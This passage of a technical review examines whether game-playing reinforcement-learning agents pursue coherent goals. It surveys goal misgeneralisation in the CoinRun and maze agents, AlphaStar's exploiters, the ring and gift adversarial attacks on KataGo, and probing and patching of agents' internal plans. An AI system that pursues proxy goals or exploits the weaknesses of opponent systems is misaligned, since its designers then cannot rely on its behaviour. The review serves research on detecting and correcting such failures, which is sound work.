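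A little variety in training largely fixes the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents sought the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which Rohin Shah co-wrote, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The original agents could evidently have learned to seek the coin, but their training did not require it.

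Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agents were pursuing instead of the coin. The agents might have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right, so the team made the wall permeable. All 114 times that an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. The critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. A tester who treated the critic's values as the agent's utility function would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

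The wall experiment also makes it less clear that these agents had a goal. "Move right and jump over whatever is in the way" is close to a fixed rule. Testing them on a level where they must first go a long way left to get further right would help show which they had. An agent aiming for a place should take the detour, while an agent following the rule should get stuck.

Another of the team's experiments involved choices more like those in a strategy game. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in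 the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already held. A StarCraft agent might go on gathering minerals after it has enough to win, because in training more minerals nearly always helped.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for a training method that avoids the problem by comparing two ways of choosing training levels. The standard way draws levels at random and maximises the average reward. If the coin is away from the wall in only one level out of 10,000, an agent that ignores the coin loses almost no reward on average. The alternative tries to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent earned and the most it could have earned. The agent's regret on the rare level is large, so that level strongly affects training. The paper proves that approximately maximising the average reward can produce goal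 misgeneralisation and that approximately minimising the largest expected regret cannot. In its grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than random selection, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

### The maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in or near the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent was a network with 3.5 million parameters, and during training its cheese had always been in the top right five-by-five block of squares. The researchers put the cheese elsewhere and collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner.

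The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these runs. In other mazes it went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither. Three distances predicted its choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". These were the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased.

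Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals depending on the context. A single utility function with discounting could also produce some of this pattern, but only if the cheese and the corner had almost the same value. An agent that valued both places and discounted later rewards would choose the cheese when it was near and the corner when the cheese was far. But these agents trained with γ = 0.999, so 50 extra steps reduce the value of a reward by only about 5 per cent. If the cheese were worth even 10 per cent more than the corner, the agent would prefer the cheese unless it was more than about 95 steps further away.

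The straight-line distance is harder to reconcile with a single goal. An agent planning a route doesn't need this distance, because the agent can't walk through walls. Yet it helped to predict the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues had allowed for the number of steps, as if seeing cheese nearby triggered a tendency to seek it. The effect is small, though. Predictions made without this distance were still right 81.7 per cent of the time. The team repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes. All 13 were less likely to seek the cheese when it was more steps away, but straight-line distance made no difference in three and had a slight opposite effect in one.

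The researchers then examined the network's channels, each of which is a grid of numbers laid over the image of the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels with 32,768 numbers in all, and in 11 of these channels high numbers marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested these 11 channels by replacing their numbers with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both, the move changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

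When the team raised a single value in one channel to 5.5, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. The team then removed the cheese and calculated the average probability per step that the agent would take the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

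Mini and colleagues also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting the difference while the agent moved made it much less likely to seek the cheese, and adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there. Doing both at once produced both effects, so the two tendencies depend on parts of the network's activity that can change separately. This result fits shard theory, as well as a planner with one utility function and a map showing two valuable places. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which would change such a planner's map but not its utility function.

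This agent never had to choose between the cheese and the corner during training, so a conflict between them did not reduce its reward. The CoinRun results suggest that adding a few training mazes with the cheese elsewhere would have largely resolved the conflict. The maze agent shows that an agent can perform well in training and still have such conflicts. Mini and colleagues studied finished networks rather than a series of checkpoints, so their results cannot show whether these conflicts become rarer as training goes on.

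### Opponents that create new situations

In a game with two sides, a tester can create unfamiliar situations without changing the map by supplying an opponent that plays in an unusual way. Vinyals and colleagues built this into AlphaStar's training because they worried that plain self-play can go in circles. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent that plays B may learn A, then C, then B again, and never improve.

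Their league deals with this by giving agents different opponents. The main agents play against themselves and all the frozen players in the league, and they more often meet the players that beat them more often. An old player that wins 60 per cent of its games against a main agent comes up six times as often as one that wins 10 per cent. The main exploiters play only the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. The league exploiters play all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

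Vinyals and colleagues measured what the exploiters contributed in a simplified setting with one map and one race. The main agents reached an Elo rating of 1,540 when they trained alone, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. On the usual Elo scale, a 284-point lead means winning about 84 per cent of games. In a separate comparison, they measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. This averaged 46 per cent for plain self-play and about 70 per cent for methods that kept old opponents in training.

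An exploiter is the nearest thing in these experiments to the trader in the money-pump argument. If AlphaStar kept switching between two plans to its disadvantage, an exploiter could learn to provoke the switching, and the resulting defeats would train AlphaStar to stop. But this training removes only the weaknesses that exploiters find. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, published in 2023, reports that exploiters trained to pursue assigned goals were much better at finding weaknesses than exploiters of AlphaStar's kind. This gives some reason to think that AlphaStar's league left weaknesses undiscovered. In its matches against people, which were not designed to reveal such weaknesses, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the server. Vinyals and colleagues note that this does not directly measure how well it would withstand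 repeated attempts to exploit it.

Two later papers looked for circles in the results between the league's players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) examined about 900 players and found that circles began to appear as exploiters joined the league. It warns that the pattern partly reflects how the league chose its players, because each one trained to beat those that came before. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) analysed 888 players and found many circles in the middle of training, when the league contained a variety of reasonably good strategies. Late in training, the newest strategies mostly dominated the rest. Vinyals and colleagues had similarly found that the mixture of players that was hardest to exploit consisted mainly of recent ones.

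These circles are not incoherent preferences. In rock-paper-scissors, rock loses to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock, even if all three players want only to win. But the circles make an agent's overall rating a poor guide to how it will do against a particular style of play, so a tester should draw opponents from many parts of the league.

### Attacks on KataGo

A striking failure against an unfamiliar opponent comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. Their adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not good at Go. It trained by repeatedly playing a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

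In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the main attack, the adversary gets KataGo's stones to form a ring around a small group of the adversary's, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo fails to defend the ring in time, although a novice can easily learn to do so. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts have used it to beat such programs without computer help.

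Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had introduced the simplest in December 2022, by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions that contained such rings. The original adversary's win rate then fell to 0, but further training of the adversary raised it to as much as 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. In the second defence, KataGo and the adversary took turns training for nine rounds, each learning to beat the latest version of the other.

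| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more such positions | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
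| After nine rounds of the arms race | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The defences and extra search made attacks harder, but attacks still succeeded. Training the new adversary in the last row took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended network. To a human, the variants of the ring attack look much alike and are about equally easy to stop, but KataGo learned to stop each variant it encountered and then lost to the next.

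For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program played at a professional level but still lost to ring attacks. The team did not test a larger network as a separate defence, but the May 2024 network was stronger than the December 2023 one and remained vulnerable.

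Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is to blame, because a program that only plays opponents with its own blind spots never loses games because of them. This weakens the argument that competition will remove every fault that could lose games, since a fault does no harm until an opponent finds it. AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to solve that problem, but nine rounds of similar training against adversaries were not enough to solve it for KataGo.

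### Whether the losses show a missing goal

In the formula for strong coherence, an agent's choice depends on each outcome's probability and utility. KataGo could be aiming steadily at a win and still lose because it badly misjudges the probability that its ring will survive. On this reading, KataGo lacks a skill, and the attacks don't show whether its goal holds. The ring attack fits this reading well because extra search, which improves KataGo's judgement without changing its goal, makes the attack less successful.

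In the gift attack, which is stranger, KataGo gives its opponent two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, and Tseng and colleagues point out that the exchange would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The move looks like a habit triggered by a local pattern, but that habit could be a tendency to rate such exchanges too highly rather than a second goal that competes with winning.

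A shard theorist could reply that this distinction means little for a network that chooses moves directly. "This ring is safe" and "do not bother defending rings" lead to the same move, and the network may not represent them separately. We can check this in KataGo because it also estimates its chance of winning. If the estimate stays high while the adversary closes in, KataGo has misjudged the position. Suppose instead that the estimate falls, and KataGo's search rates an available saving move above the one the network keeps choosing without search. Then something other than the estimated chance of winning is influencing the network's choice.

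To test whether an agent in a strategy game aims to win, the tester has to make winning easy and give the agent something else to pursue. For example, the enemy in StarCraft might have one undefended building left, whose destruction would end the match, while a large, harmless part of its army stands in the opposite direction. An agent that aims to win would destroy the building, while one that has learned to hunt enemy units would competently pursue the army instead. The tester should first confirm that the agent can destroy the building when no army is present, to rule out lack of skill as the cause of a failure. For OpenAI Five, the alternative should be gold, which the agent was directly rewarded for gaining. Neither OpenAI's paper nor DeepMind's reports a test of this kind, and outsiders cannot run one without the weights.

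### Counting preference cycles

A different test does not require the tester to guess what the agent is pursuing. It offers the agent pairs drawn from three objects and checks whether the choices fit any ranking at all:

1. Choose three objects, A, B and C, that the agent can reach with equal ease.
2. Offer A with B, B with C, and C with A, and record which object the agent goes to.
3. Repeat each offer many times in different places, swapping the positions of the objects so that a habit of turning left does not look like a preference.
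4. Count a cycle if the agent usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse of all three.

Each of the three pairs has two possible results, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. Two of them are cycles, so an agent that chooses at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time. A trained agent has to produce cycles less often than that for its choices to count as evidence of a ranking.

The repetitions matter because an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still make mistakes. Suppose it chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time, B over C 80 per cent, and A over C 94 per cent. A single score for each object would predict these rates under the same kind of rule as MEG's. If the tester offers each pair only once, this agent will appear to have cyclic preferences about 7.5 per cent of the time. With 100 offers of each pair, the chance of a false cycle is negligible.

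Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come close to this test. They trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes, each with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal object and others on two in succession, and many had never seen more than one object in a maze. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, whose features included one colour and two shapes that had never belonged to a training goal, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

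Brown and Young tested whether an agent's choices were consistent with a ranking by giving every object a score and assuming that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores predicted the preferred object 89.73 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Training had not required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, so this is evidence that some coherence can appear without direct pressure for it.

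But the result favours strong coherence over shard theory less than it might seem to. Brown and Young found that the scores mostly came from separate attractions to colours and shapes. An agent trained to find a red cross, for example, strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects. An attraction to crosses and a weaker attraction to red together produce a consistent ranking, even if each is a simple learned tendency. The 100 episodes also took place in different mazes, and averaging over them hides any effect of the situation. The cheese-seeking agent would pass such a test with a steady preference of about 71 per cent for cheese, although its choice in any one maze depended on where the cheese was.

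The order of training mattered too. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second shared none of them. A model based only on the last stage of training predicted their choices clearly worse than one based on the whole history. OpenAI Five's designers changed its reward settings several times in ten months, so its final policy may keep some tendencies that earlier settings rewarded.

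Brown and Young did not count cycles, so the 10 per cent of wrong predictions may come from cycles, from noise or from a poor fit. They have released their data, so anyone could do the count. Their 24 objects form 2,024 groups of three, and random choice would produce about 506 cycles per agent. Testing whether cycles become rarer with training would need new runs, because Brown and Young trained each kind of agent with only one random seed and compared different training histories, not successive checkpoints.

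Such a study should count only groups in which the agent has a clear preference within each pair. An untrained network chooses almost at random, which gives a rate of cycles near 25 per cent, and without this restriction the rate would fall just because the agent had become more decisive. The study should also repeat the offers in different contexts, such as with and without an enemy nearby, while keeping the consequences of each choice the same. An agent might have no cycles in either context and still rank the objects A, B, C in one and C, B, A in the other. No single utility function over the objects could explain that reversal, and counting cycles within each context would not reveal it.

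## Decoding future plans from an agent's hidden state

Tests of behaviour can show whether an agent's choices fit a single ranking, but two agents can make the same choice for different reasons. Berner and colleagues raise this problem for OpenAI Five. When a hero hits an enemy tower, the agent may have been planning the attack, or it may just be dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. An agent that pursues one goal through a 40-minute match has to take some actions to prepare for much later ones. If it does this by planning, its network should contain some trace of the plan before the attack starts.

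### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that a tester trains to predict something from a network's internal state. In OpenAI Five, the obvious state to use is the hidden state of the LSTM, a list of 4,096 numbers that the network updates at every step. The tester records this list at many moments, notes what happened next in the match, and trains the probe to connect the two. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

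p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The tester tries the probe on new matches. If it predicts well, a simple calculation can extract the information from the hidden state, though the agent may not use that information.

Earlier studies used probes to find out what information about the present an agent's hidden state contained. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, a 2018 paper from DeepMind, applied linear probes to an agent that played capture the flag. The team found, for example, that single neurons responded to whether an opponent was holding the agent's flag.

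### The OpenAI Five study

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, used probes to predict the future instead. They expected the LSTM's memory to hold information about plans, because they could see few other ways for the agent to keep its actions consistent over long stretches of a match. They fed the hidden state into small neural networks, which they called hidden state decoders. The decoders predicted several things:

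- team objectives, meaning whether this hero would help to destroy a particular enemy building
- enemy objectives, meaning whether the enemy would destroy one of the team's own buildings
- where on the map the hero would go
- future gold, kills and deaths
- the hero's final rank in wealth within its team
- which side would win.

Most of the decoders learned from the hidden state without changing the agent, but according to Berner and colleagues, training the win predictor also adjusted the agent's own network very slightly, "for historical reasons". The win predictor's success is therefore weaker evidence of what the agent would have learned from playing alone.

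The agent trained on slices of play lasting 34 seconds, or 256 steps, so the decoders often had to learn about a tower that would fall after the slice had ended. Raiman and colleagues solved this with a rule that works backwards through time:

y(t) = max(γ · y(t+1), x(t))

Here x(t) is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and y(t) is the label the decoder should learn to output at step t. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor of γ for each step further back. If several events lie ahead, the label depends only on the nearest one, because the rule takes the maximum. For gold and kills, the label is the sum of the discounted rewards instead.

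Raiman and colleagues set γ to 1 − 1/900. Sixty seconds is about 450 steps, so the label a minute before a tower falls is

(1 − 1/900)⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Now suppose a slice ends 40 seconds before the tower falls. At the end of the slice, the rule uses the decoder's own prediction in place of the missing label. An accurate decoder outputs about 0.72 there, because the event is 300 steps away. Twenty seconds earlier in the slice, the label is 0.72 discounted over another 150 steps, which again comes to 0.61. The decoder can therefore learn about events outside the slice, but at first it learns partly from its own inaccurate predictions.

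An output of 0.61 could mean that the tower will certainly fall in a minute or that it has a 61 per cent chance of falling immediately, so the output is not the probability that the tower will fall.

### Results over training

Raiman and colleagues trained decoders on checkpoints from version 0, which was untrained, to version 56,000. They used 4,000 games to choose the cut-off above which a decoder's output counted as a prediction, then tested it on another 1,000. They reported recall, the share of real events that the decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of predictions that came true.

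Prediction of the team's own objectives peaked around version 10,000, while prediction of enemy objectives kept improving until version 56,000. Raiman and colleagues also measured how early a decoder first predicted each event correctly, and found that predictions came earlier with more training. They concluded that they had evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, although they wrote "minutes" in their abstract.

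The version numbers match those of Rerun, the agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the Finals. If the checkpoints came from that run, the peak at version 10,000 came before the designers first changed the settings, at about version 15,000, so training time is a good explanation for the rise to that peak. The later improvement in predicting enemy objectives came while the designers were raising team spirit and lengthening the horizon, which may have contributed to it.

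Raiman and colleagues plotted how early the decoder predicted events only for versions 0 and 56,000, so the plot cannot show whether the agent began to look further ahead in the first week or the last. The warning time also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, a perfect decoder would predict an event that was certain to happen at most 61 seconds ahead. With a cut-off of 0.4, the limit would be about 110 seconds. The paper does not give the cut-offs, so they could account for part of the difference between the two versions.

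The paper also doesn't say whether it used the same 1,000 games for every version. If each checkpoint played its own games, the decoders for later checkpoints had different events to predict. Strong teams may take towers in a more orderly way, which would make the loss of a tower easier to predict regardless of what was in the hidden state.

### From prediction to plan

In the first game of OpenAI Five's April 2019 match against the world champions, for example, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before OpenAI Five was about to destroy them. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower inside the enemy base, then dropped the prediction when an enemy hero came to defend it.

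Berner and colleagues describe a case where a decoder tracked a hero's part in an attack rather than whether the building would be destroyed. The prediction that two heroes would help destroy a tower rose when they attacked it and fell to zero when enemy heroes chased them away, although their team's computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower half a minute later. They describe this as a change of plan, but a spectator who saw the two heroes running away would also have stopped expecting them to take the tower.

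The clearest reason for caution is that the decoders could also predict when the enemy would destroy one of the team's own buildings, which the agent was certainly not planning. They also predicted heroes' deaths, which the reward function penalised. In one sequence, the decoder predicted a hero's death, but the hero narrowly escaped. The hidden state evidently contains information about events that the agent expects or tries to avoid, so predicting an event from it does not show that the agent intends that event. Predictions of the team's own attacks could rest on the same kind of information.

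An agent can also behave consistently without storing a plan. Suppose it has a habit of sending its hero to attack the nearest weak tower. Each step towards that tower brings the hero closer to it, so the agent keeps choosing the same tower based on the hero's position, without remembering its earlier choice. A decoder could predict the attack a minute ahead from the hero's position and direction, both of which are in the hidden state because the agent needs them to play.

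OpenAI Five's training gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The training algorithm traced the effect of the LSTM's memory back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. It therefore could not directly teach the network to store an intention for use a minute later, though the network could still have learned to do so indirectly.

### What a raw-observation control would settle

Raiman and colleagues do not report a comparison between their decoders and probes given only the raw observations, such as the positions and health of visible units, the time since the start of the match and the hero's previous action. If such a probe predicted tower attacks as well as the decoders did, the study would show only that these attacks are predictable from the visible situation. If the probe did much worse, the network's processing of the observations must have made the attacks easier to predict.

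For a fair comparison, the baseline probe also needs past observations. The LSTM's hidden state can retain where an enemy hero was before it disappeared from view, but a probe given only the current observation lacks this information. If the hidden-state probe predicts better than that baseline, the reason might therefore be memory rather than planning.

Comparing decoders that read the hidden state with a probe that reads the full observation history tests how easily the information can be extracted. The network computes its hidden state from its observations, so the hidden state cannot contain more information about the match than the complete record of those observations. A powerful enough probe on that record could in principle do as well as the hidden-state decoders by doing all of the network's calculations itself, so both probes need to be small and of the same type.

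The untrained network in the study serves as a rough control because it had no plans. The graph of F1 scores starts with this network, version 0, and its axis runs only from about 0.60 to 0.85. Even with random weights, then, the hidden state seems to have held enough information for a fairly good score. Only the improvement above that starting level needs explaining.

A second type of control tests whether the decoder is doing the work. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, proposed training the same probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

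Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that is right 85 per cent of the time on real labels and 60 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of 25 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones of similar accuracy on a simple grammar task. The OpenAI Five decoders had several layers, and Raiman and colleagues report no test with random labels.

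A probe could also rely on the match clock, since certain towers tend to fall at certain times. In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), a study of language-model agents, a probe of the hidden state explained about 85 per cent of the variation in how strongly an earlier plan still showed in the network. A model given only the number of steps elapsed explained 58 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for such effects by shuffling the real labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. In Dota 2, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels only among moments from the same minute of different matches.

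### The missing control in a smaller game

Two studies of agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, included the comparison with raw observations. Their results were rather different, although both examined a DRC agent. A DRC agent's memory consists of grids of numbers laid over the puzzle, and the agent updates these grids several times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Other probes predicted where it would push boxes. Probes given the agent's memory far outperformed those given the raw puzzle.

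In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) found a smaller advantage. They trained large networks to predict an agent's next five moves, with and without its internal state. For the DRC agent, the internal state moderately improved these predictions, but it did not help predict whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agent may have ignored the blue colour because it had no effect on the reward.

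The strength of the control probably accounts for much of the difference, because a weak control makes the agent's memory look more impressive. Bush and colleagues gave their raw-observation probes only one square or a three-by-three patch, and a linear probe can calculate little from that. Chung and colleagues used a much more powerful network and gave it the whole puzzle.

Chung and colleagues also found a moderate improvement for IMPALA, an agent they classify as non-planning. Better predictions from the internal state than from raw observations are therefore not enough to show that the state contains a plan. They suggest that predictions improved for both agents either because the internal state contains plans or because it describes the puzzle in a form that is easier to learn from. By contrast, the predictor's accuracy rose from 40 to 87 per cent when they gave it the explicit plan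 of MuZero, a program that searches through possible moves.

An experiment by Bush and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. They made the DRC agent wait five steps before it could act. The board did not change during the wait, but the probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved as it updated its memory another 15 times. New observations cannot explain this improvement, so the agent seems to have been refining its plan while it waited.

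They also saved a checkpoint after every million steps of the first 50 million. The more accurate a checkpoint's probes were, the more additional puzzles it solved when given time to wait. DragonGod asked for this kind of evidence, but it shows growth in planning, which an agent could have without strong coherence. Bush and colleagues then altered the agent's memory to see whether its route changed, a causal test that no one ran on OpenAI Five.

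### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the best-controlled study of a strong game agent over the course of training, but it covers knowledge of the position, not plans. The team tested when in training and where in AlphaZero's network a linear probe could find concepts from human chess, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores features of a position separately.

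Each of the network's 20 main layers outputs 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint, and penalised probes that used many of the numbers. They took all the positions from a fixed collection of human games, so a change in a probe's accuracy between checkpoints had to come from the network. As controls, they trained some probes on the raw board position and others to predict random numbers.

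For concepts with a range of values, the measure of accuracy was r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. Many concepts became easier to predict starting at about 32,000 of the million training steps. Stockfish's overall score for a position was hard to predict early on, but its r² exceeded 0.75 in the tenth layer by 64,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar results.

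A probe of AlphaZero could count each side's pieces at every stage of training, but so could a probe of the raw board. Without this comparison, researchers could have mistaken the count for something AlphaZero had learned. Some other concepts, including threats, were easier to find in early layers than in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses them in intermediate calculations and then discards them or stores them in a more complex form. If OpenAI Five does something similar, a probe of the LSTM alone could miss part of its planning.

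One concept, whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, did involve the future. Probes could detect it, and their accuracy rose through the layers. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search. That is a much shorter horizon than the 30 to 90 seconds claimed for OpenAI Five, but the chess study has better controls.

The team also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on material, meaning the value of each side's pieces. King safety and piece mobility became important much later. The simpler explanation for this shift is that AlphaZero was always estimating the chance of winning and gradually learned what affects it. Someone looking only at the early network, however, might conclude that its goal was to win pieces. Changes in what a network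 represents can therefore look like changes in its goal.

McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself. A network can also contain knowledge before the agent can use it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) combined probes with tests of play for an AlphaZero agent in the board game Hex. The network contained some information about a connection called a bridge early in training, but the agent could not act on it until about 60 per cent of the way through.

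Probes can find only what the tester thinks to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead extracted new concepts from AlphaZero without human labels, then tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them. A StarCraft agent might also base its plans on concepts that no list of towers and bases would include.

### AlphaStar and newer agents

No published study appears to have probed AlphaStar's hidden state for plans, and none since 2019 appears to have done so for a reinforcement-learning agent comparable to OpenAI Five. Researchers have instead studied puzzle agents, board-game agents and language models.

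One of the newest studies, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), tested open language models on poker, a hidden-identity game and simple two-player matrix games. It used linear probes to read the models' beliefs about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy. It also ran the control that the OpenAI Five study lacked, training the same kind of probe on the information stated in the prompt. The control probe did almost as well as the original probes at estimating how often the opponent chose each action. But it stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, so the models had calculated something that the control probe could not.

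The models then made poor use of what they had calculated. In about 95 per cent of games, they would have earned a higher payoff by acting optimally on the decoded beliefs. A StarCraft agent could have the same weakness, so a tester who found an accurate forecast of the enemy's attack in the agent's hidden state might wrongly assume that the agent based its defence on that forecast.

### A better-controlled version of the experiment

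OpenAI could repeat the study on Rerun, if it still has the checkpoints. Outsiders could run it on DI-star, the StarCraft agent with public weights, after training several new series of checkpoints with different random seeds:

1. Collect a fixed set of positions from recorded matches. Run each checkpoint's network over the match up to that point to fill its memory, then let it take control against a fixed opponent.
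2. Save every match to its end, so that all labels come from real events and none from a decoder's guesses.
3. Train linear probes to predict which enemy base the agent will attack in the next 30, 60 and 90 seconds. Add small multi-layer probes to see whether the results depend on the type.
4. Put whole matches into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring moments of one match are so similar that a probe could otherwise succeed by memorising them.
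5. Train the same probes on other inputs and on labels shuffled within the same minute of play.

Giving a probe every observation from the last two minutes would mean millions of numbers, so the tester could use a snapshot every ten seconds instead. Each alternative input removes a different explanation:

| Input to the probe | What it means if this probe does as well as one using the trained hidden state |
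|---|---|
| Match clock | Attacks simply tend to happen at certain times |
| Current observation | The visible situation is enough to predict the attack |
| Snapshots of the last two minutes | Remembering the past is enough, without a stored plan |
| Hidden state of an untrained copy | Training added nothing that the probe could use |

Running the same comparison on enemy attacks would address the main weakness of the original study. Suppose the F1 score for predicting the agent's own attacks rises from 0.70 with the snapshots to 0.80 with the trained hidden state, but the score for enemy attacks rises only from 0.70 to 0.72. General skill at reading the game would probably have helped both predictions, so the difference would suggest that the hidden state contains information about the agent's own intentions. The opponent should be a different program, because a copy of the agent might attack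 in ways that the agent's own intentions help to predict.

The tester can make the comparison stricter by replaying one position many times. Because the agent chooses partly at random, it may attack the northern base in half of the replays and the southern base in the rest. The tester would look at moments after the agent has begun to choose a target but before its army moves differently in the two groups of replays. If the hidden state predicts the target at those moments and the visible history does not, the agent has probably already committed to one base.

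A growing advantage across checkpoints and seeds would show that training makes the agent plan more. Testing whether the plans serve a single goal requires a further comparison, because a contextual heuristic can also trigger a long plan. The tester could force each attack in turn at each position to find the better one, as in the smaller version of MEG. If the agent is strongly coherent, its decoded plan should usually match the better attack in both familiar and unfamiliar positions, as long as the agent can judge which attack is better.

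## Checking that an internal plan causes the moves

Suppose a probe predicts from a StarCraft agent's memory that the agent will attack the northern base, and a minute later it does. The memory may have guided the attack, or another part of the network may have picked the target from the visible situation and left a trace in memory that nothing else uses. To tell which, the tester can edit the memory until the probe predicts an attack on the southern base, without changing the game. If the army now goes south, the stored information helps cause the attack and counts as a plan. If the army still goes north, the information the probe found is only a by-product.

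No published study has edited a plan inside AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. The closest experiments used a chess network and agents that play Sokoban.

### Patching and steering

The numbers that a network computes on its way from input to output are called activations. Activation patching copies some of them from one run into another:

1. Run the network on a position and record the probability it gives to the best move.
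2. Run it on a slightly altered position, where that move is no longer good, and save the activations.
3. Run the original position again, but replace the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the probability of the original best move falls.

A large fall means the network needed the information stored there. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the maze agent's cheese channels between mazes.

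Steering does not need a second run. The tester adds a chosen list of numbers w to the activations h:

h′ = h + αw

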